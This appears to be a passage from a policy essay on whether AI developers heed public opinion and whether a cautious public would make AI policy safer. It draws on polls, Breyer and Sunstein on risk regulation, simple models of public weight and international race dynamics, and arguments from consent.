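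That isn't proof, because "sufficient regulation" is vague, while OpenAI can act directly on a request about political content. OpenAI also refused two permissive requests in 2025, at least at first, and by September 2026 it was asking for mandatory rules. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI said deployment needed public oversight and then never consulted the public about it. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was willing to spend heavily against the majority's view, but his donation doesn't establish what the company as a whole would do.

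#### Anthropic

The accusation doesn't fit Anthropic well, because it has mostly sided with the public on regulation. It gave qualified support to California's bill, opposed a ban on state rules and helped fund candidates who want stricter ones. That doesn't show that it listens to the public, since a company that already agrees with the majority doesn't have to choose between its own views and theirs. Its own exercise was as narrow as OpenAI's. Polls showed majorities for slowing down in 2023, and Amodei called for it in 2026, citing the risks. A better test will come if Anthropic decides that some risk has been solved while most people still want to wait.

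#### Meta

Meta has used the best method for consulting people but has given the least information about what it did with the results. It opposed California's bill, funded candidates friendly to AI and saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, so its policy positions have been further from the public's than Anthropic's have. But to show that Meta discounts public opinion selectively, we would need an example of it changing something because the public asked. Its account is too vague to provide one, or to show whether its forums had much influence on its products.

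#### Investors and other developers

Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in a developer but aren't developers themselves, have openly spent money to prevent rules that most voters support. Google opposed California's bill and xAI's owner supported it, but there is too little evidence to judge how either company has used public input.

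## Does public input threaten safety if the public is the more cautious side?

Developers could defend their narrow consultations by arguing that public influence over bigger decisions would make AI less safe. This seems odd when most people want slower and more regulated AI than the companies have offered, but a cautious public could still demand the wrong precautions, or the right ones too late.

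### Who makes the argument

People seem more often to assume than to argue that public input threatens safety. Tech Policy Press' *The participatory turn*, which favours public participation, remarks that "it is rare to hear loud arguments against democratization of AI". Less prominent arguments are easier to find. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight common ones, all of which they consider misconceptions.

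Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, comes closest to defending the claim. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he warned in September 2025 that a popular movement was "likely to be captured by reductive overtones and ultimately muddy the policy conversation". He was objecting to a mass movement that safety groups deliberately fund and organise, which is much narrower than public influence in general. In reply to a reader, he wrote that "democratic engagement with these issues is clearly important".

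Leicht also sees existing public opinion as an advantage for safety, and thinks public pressure has already protected some safety rules. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and he gives much of the credit to opposition that politicians believed was genuine. He fears that a sponsored movement would make such opposition look manufactured.

### A careless public

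Majorities for caution are strong evidence that people care about AI's dangers, and that giving them more say would not weaken the rules. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 Americans to choose between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation. In the institute's June 2026 poll, the split was 63% to 17%. The later poll covered only likely voters, but it looks as if people who had been unsure moved towards a ban, while support for leaving AI unregulated hardly changed.

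People can want AI to develop slowly and still pay little attention to a particular danger. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This drop is hard to reconcile with AP-NORC's finding that about eight in ten Americans think it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, though differences between the questions may explain much of the conflict. If the drop is real, the public could be losing interest in one of the dangers that worry safety specialists most.

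### A frightened public

The best-known argument against letting public fear guide safety rules predates modern AI. It appears in *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, a 1993 book by Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court soon afterwards. Zubler (1994) explains in a review that the circle begins when people misjudge risks and Congress responds to their alarm with strong but badly aimed laws. Regulators then have to fill gaps in the science with assumptions that look arbitrary, so the public trusts them less and presses for even stricter rules.

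One of Breyer's examples is a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, a swamp where no children ate dirt. Children could already have eaten the dirt there for 70 days a year without harm, and another $9.3 million of cleaning raised that to 245 days. Breyer also found that a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. That $4.2 billion would save 42,000 lives if regulators could buy safety elsewhere at the cabin rule's price. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies.

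*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) gives evidence that the public and experts rank risks differently. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the two groups' rankings. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, which the agency's experts did not consider high risks. The public ranked radon in homes near the bottom, while the experts ranked it high. The agency noticed that its spending seemed to follow the public's list.

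Sunstein, a legal scholar, partly blames the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder, and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. He concludes that "what matters, most of the time, is actual risk, not perceived risk".

This argument is more relevant to AI because most of the public is cautious, and a worried public can misdirect far more effort than an indifferent one. Data centres are the obvious example, since limiting them does little for AI safety directly. The Effective Altruism Forum essay contrasts the world's largest AI safety protest, which drew around 300 people, with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

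Still, most opponents of data centres have local reasons, so they aren't misjudging how dangerous AI is, which would be the mistake Breyer described. The risk is that politicians could restrict data centres, claim to have met the public's demand for AI rules, and do nothing about testing models. Leicht similarly says that many policies would satisfy people who "want AI regulation" without making AI much safer.

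Breyer's solution also fits AI less well than it fits toxic waste. He could compare public fears with estimates of deaths, though *Regulating Risks* (Pollak, 1995) questioned the supposedly scientific side of such comparisons even for pollution. Nobody has a record of deaths from AI escaping human control. AI experts disagree about its dangers, and in Pew's survey they were about as likely as the public to fear too little government regulation. An insulated panel of AI experts might therefore be about as strict as voters on some questions.

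The availability heuristic could also make people too calm. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance without a recent flood, and that demand for earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then falls steadily. People have no example of an unprecedented AI catastrophe to remember, so they may worry too little about one beforehand and demand too much caution just after a lesser accident.

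Experts and the public sometimes disagree about values rather than facts. At Breyer's confirmation hearing, Senator Joe Biden argued that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do, but fear the reactors more. If he was right, better statistics would not change their minds. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a reply to Sunstein, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues similarly argue that people's cultural values shape what they fear. Someone might likewise want more protection from a machine takeover than from an equally deadly and equally likely disease. Experts can say how likely each is, but they have no special authority over which should matter more.

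The philosopher Nick Bostrom told UnHerd in 2023 that he worried about a more extreme overreaction, in which AI could become so stigmatised that governments banned it permanently. He said that never developing advanced AI would be tragic, but he thought this unlikely and said people should be more concerned about AI than they were. Few Americans want a complete stop even now, so a permanent ban on all AI still looks unlikely. A ban on superhuman AI is more likely, since 30% of those polled for the Future of Life Institute said nobody should ever develop it.

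### Slow and captured processes

Even if the public has sensible views, the resulting policy might not be sensible, because someone has to turn those views into rules. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that nothing about AI creates a special need for this participation, that it duplicates existing institutions, and that it uses resources in a way that leads to injustice. He also thinks it would create moral oversights of its own and is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters want to address. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. His objections to mass participation don't justify letting developers decide alone.

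In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) accept that participation is slow and expensive, but think it is worthwhile if representative groups get real power. They worry more that companies will use consultation to make their own plans look legitimate, which critics call participation-washing. They borrow Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation. On its lowest rungs people have no influence, in the middle they are consulted but their answers get little weight, and at the top they share or control the decision. Most of the developers' public input exercises belong around the middle, because the companies chose the subjects and decided what to do with the answers.

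Leicht worries that other political causes could capture an AI safety movement. To grow large enough to matter, it would have to attract people who care about jobs, the environment or corporate power, and they might eventually set its direction. He also thinks movements are bad at changing their demands. He says that if one had formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, its central demand would already have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could count road deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no similar number to show whether a new demand would work better than the old one.

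A cautious majority can have its demands delayed or diverted as easily as a careless one, so polls showing majority caution don't resolve these concerns. The defeat of the ban on state AI laws is better evidence, because it shows public pressure can sometimes work quickly. But blocking a proposal is much easier than writing a good law and updating it as the technology changes.

Delay also favours whoever wants fewer restrictions, because companies usually keep building while a public process deliberates. Someone who thinks AI needs stricter rules could therefore respond by speeding up the process or pausing development until it finishes, instead of leaving the decision to companies. An essay published by Publix admits that democratic institutions are slow and open to manipulation, but argues that control by corporate boards is worse. The comparison is fair, because developers' decisions are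 also open to capture, particularly by investors.

### How much weight should the public have?

A simple model shows when a cautious public makes policy safer. Suppose we can score the strictness of AI policy from 0 to 10. Let d be the strictness developers would choose, p what the public wants, and r what safety requires. Let w be the public's weight, from 0 (developers decide alone) to 1 (the public decides alone). Then:

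policy = d + w(p − d)

Suppose that d is lower than both r and p. Without the public, policy is too lax by r − d. Public influence makes it stricter by w(p − d). If that increase is smaller than the shortfall, it closes part of the gap. If it is larger, policy becomes too strict, but it remains closer to r than it was until the increase reaches twice the original shortfall. Public influence therefore reduces the error only if:

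w(p − d) < 2(r − d)

When d = 3 and p = 7, a safety requirement of r = 6 gives the condition 4w < 6, which holds for any weight up to 1. If safety requires only r = 4, the condition is 4w < 2, so the public's weight has to be less than one half.

| Public's weight (w) | Policy | Error if r = 6 | Error if r = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
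| 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The polls suggest that p has generally been higher than d, but they can't measure r. People who expect advanced AI to be very dangerous will put r near 6 or higher and see public influence as a correction. People who think ordinary testing is enough may put it at 4 and worry about giving the public too much weight. If r is below 3, developers are already too strict, and giving this public any influence makes the error worse.

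Shared control is a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know r but thinks 4 and 6 are equally likely. The average error is then 2 if either side decides alone, and 1 for any weight between 0.25 and 0.75.

The result also depends on treating excessive laxness and excessive strictness as equally bad. If each point of laxness does three times as much harm as a point of strictness, perhaps because a catastrophe can't be undone, the 2 in the condition becomes a 4. With r = 4, the condition is then 4w < 4, so any weight short of complete public control helps. Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban is a reason to count strictness as more harmful, because a mistake on that side could also be irreversible.

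The value of p also depends on which options people are offered. American voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban when they could choose between them. If standards score 5 and a ban scores 7, then p = 5 and the condition becomes 2w < 2(r − 3). Even with r = 4, any weight below 1 then reduces the error. Public influence is therefore less likely to go too far when people can choose among realistic policies than when a campaign offers them only a ban.

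The model is crude because it assumes that everyone agrees on what "stricter" means and that the process delivers what the public wants. If a movement has drifted to another cause, or a company has chosen the questions, policy moves towards something else, and giving public input more weight may not help at all.

### Stricter about what?

Someone who wants AI companies to slow down may not want their own chatbot to refuse more requests. The pace of AI development affects everyone, while a refusal mostly frustrates the person who asked. We therefore can't infer how permissive people want an assistant to be from their support for slowing or banning AI.

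OpenAI's 2025 exercise suggests that the public may be less cautious than developers on some product rules (p lower than d), since participants asked for more erotica and more tailored political content than the company would then allow. If developers are already too permissive on these rules, giving the public more weight would make the error larger. The worry about a careless public is therefore more plausible for some product rules than for the pace of development, and a developer could reasonably give the public different amounts of influence over the two.

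### Slower development and careless rivals

The public could also be right that AI is dangerous but wrong that slowing down at home would make it safer. Executives have long warned that foreign rivals would benefit from a slowdown, and President Trump opposes one because he thinks China would gain an advantage. This is a safety argument, and not only one about national power, if the rival is also less careful. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a careful country leads a less careful one in the race to build a very powerful AI.

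- If both go fast, the careful country has an 80% chance of finishing first, with a 10% risk of disaster. The rival has a 20% chance, with a 30% risk. The total risk is 8% + 6% = 14%.
- If only the careful country slows down, its own risk falls to 5%, but the rival now finishes first half the time. The total risk is 2.5% + 15% = 17.5%.
- If both slow down, the odds of winning stay at 80% and 20%, and each country's risk halves. The total risk is 4% + 3% = 7%.

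In this example, slowing down unilaterally makes disaster more likely, so the executives' argument isn't just an excuse. But this result depends on how far behind the rival is. If slowing down raised the rival's chance of finishing first to only 30%, the total risk would be 12.5%, which is lower than if both went fast. Slowing down lowers the total risk as long as that chance stays below 36%. A country with a long lead can therefore slow down somewhat without raising the total risk.

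The example also shows why the usual reply is to slow everyone down. A law could slow American companies, and many voters seem to want to restrain foreign developers too. TIME reported that in the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, 50% wanted the US to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted the US to build one as fast as possible to outpace China.

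Countries that want coordination may not get others to agree to it. Leicht argues in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that countries might never be ready to agree on preventive rules. Still, in September 2026, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, backed the calls for a pause and invited the leading labs to discuss how the EU could help the industry regulate its pace, according to the Greek news site Dnews. But an agreement that could slow the race would have to include the US and China.

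Delay could add danger even without a rival. Bostrom would like advanced AI to arrive before radical advances in biotechnology and nanotechnology, because a good outcome with AI could help us handle the other two. If each technology carried a 10% risk of extinction, facing all three in turn would give a total risk of 27% (1 − 0.9³), while getting AI first and using it to remove the other risks would give 10%. This supports haste only if hurrying doesn't make AI itself much more dangerous. In this example, waiting would be safer than rushing if rushed AI carried a risk above 27%. Bostrom also says we need time to prepare for AI. His argument is much stronger against a delay of centuries than against a pause of a year or two.

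### Risks that people haven't accepted

Another reason to listen to the public doesn't depend on how well people judge risks. People may choose to climb mountains, but they may not force a stranger to join them, even if the climb is safer than the stranger believes. If advanced AI could kill people who never chose to build or use it, those people seem entitled to some say over whether developers may take that risk.

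Bostrom makes part of this argument when he says that everyone will face some of the risk from superintelligence "whether they want it or not". He concludes that everyone should also get a share of the benefits, which is weaker than a right to refuse. Maas and Moreno Inglés go further, writing that in modern societies "we cannot opt out of AI anymore", since medicine, finance and the courts all use it. They add that the people affected would have real control only if they could refuse a system before anyone develops it. Himmelreich denies that AI creates any new coercion. His reply is more convincing for an ordinary product than for a system that might cause a global catastrophe, because that would also kill people who had avoided AI.

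The argument from consent is hard to apply generally because almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking each one for permission, and modern life would stop if everyone could veto every risk. In his review of Breyer, Zubler describes a substitute for consent that economists use. Regulators estimate what people would demand in return for accepting a small risk, and try to reach the result that fully informed people would have agreed on. He adds that no amount of money would persuade someone to accept near-certain death. The argument from consent is therefore much stronger against a serious chance of extinction than against the everyday harms of a chatbot.

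Compensation might make some people more willing to accept AI's risks, though money couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction. According to Qureshi (2026), Jasmine Sun, who follows populist opposition to AI, thinks public anger will continue until people feel they will share in AI's gains.

Delay also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. A patient might die waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered, although a company that holds back a technology doesn't harm her in the same way as one that endangers her. A majority vote can't fully settle the question of consent, because the outvoted minority would still bear the risk, and Americans can't consent on behalf of Nigerians or Indians, who have no vote over companies in California. The argument from consent therefore supports giving the public real influence and favours international decisions over national ones, but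 it doesn't show that any one country's majority is entitled to the final word.

### Letting majorities add safeguards but not remove them

Someone who finds that argument persuasive but still fears a careless public might prefer a one-way rule. Experts or existing law would set a minimum level of protection, and majorities could add safeguards but not remove any. Some US federal environmental laws work similarly, allowing states to set stricter limits than the national ones but not looser ones. Voters could then require companies to test their models for longer, but they couldn't vote to end testing.

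The obvious objection is that a rule that counts public opinion only when it is cautious is selective. It seems to let people who favour safety discount public opinion when it doesn't suit them, which is what critics accuse developers of doing.

The principle of consent partly answers the charge that it is selective to follow public opinion only when it favors caution. A patient can refuse an operation that a surgeon recommends but can't force the surgeon to perform a dangerous one, and we don't accuse the hospital of respecting her wishes selectively. Similarly, the public can refuse a risk without being entitled to impose one, since a majority that voted to remove a safeguard would also be accepting danger on behalf of everyone who voted against. This rule applies whatever the polls show, whereas selective discounting means choosing which polls to believe after seeing the results.

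That answer works only if we can tell which policies are safeguards. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, argues that there are risks on all sides and that precautions create dangers of their own. In one of Breyer's examples, officials designed sewage rules to save one life every five years. But the rules encouraged people to burn the waste instead, which would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for each life saved. A strict one-way rule would have let a majority adopt this supposed safeguard but not repeal it. An AI pause that handed the lead to a careless rival could be the same kind of mistake.

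The rule also protects against the less likely problem, because in the model it matters only when p is lower than d, and polls on the pace of AI mostly suggest that p is higher. With d = 3, p = 7 and r = 4, the rule would not stop a cautious public from making policy too strict.

A better version of the rule would let majorities repeal any safeguards they had added, but not the original minimum. New safeguards would expire unless a review found that they reduced risk overall. Even then, supporters should defend the rule because it protects people from risks that others would impose on them, not simply because it respects public opinion. They should be willing to defend it when most voters want the safeguards gone.
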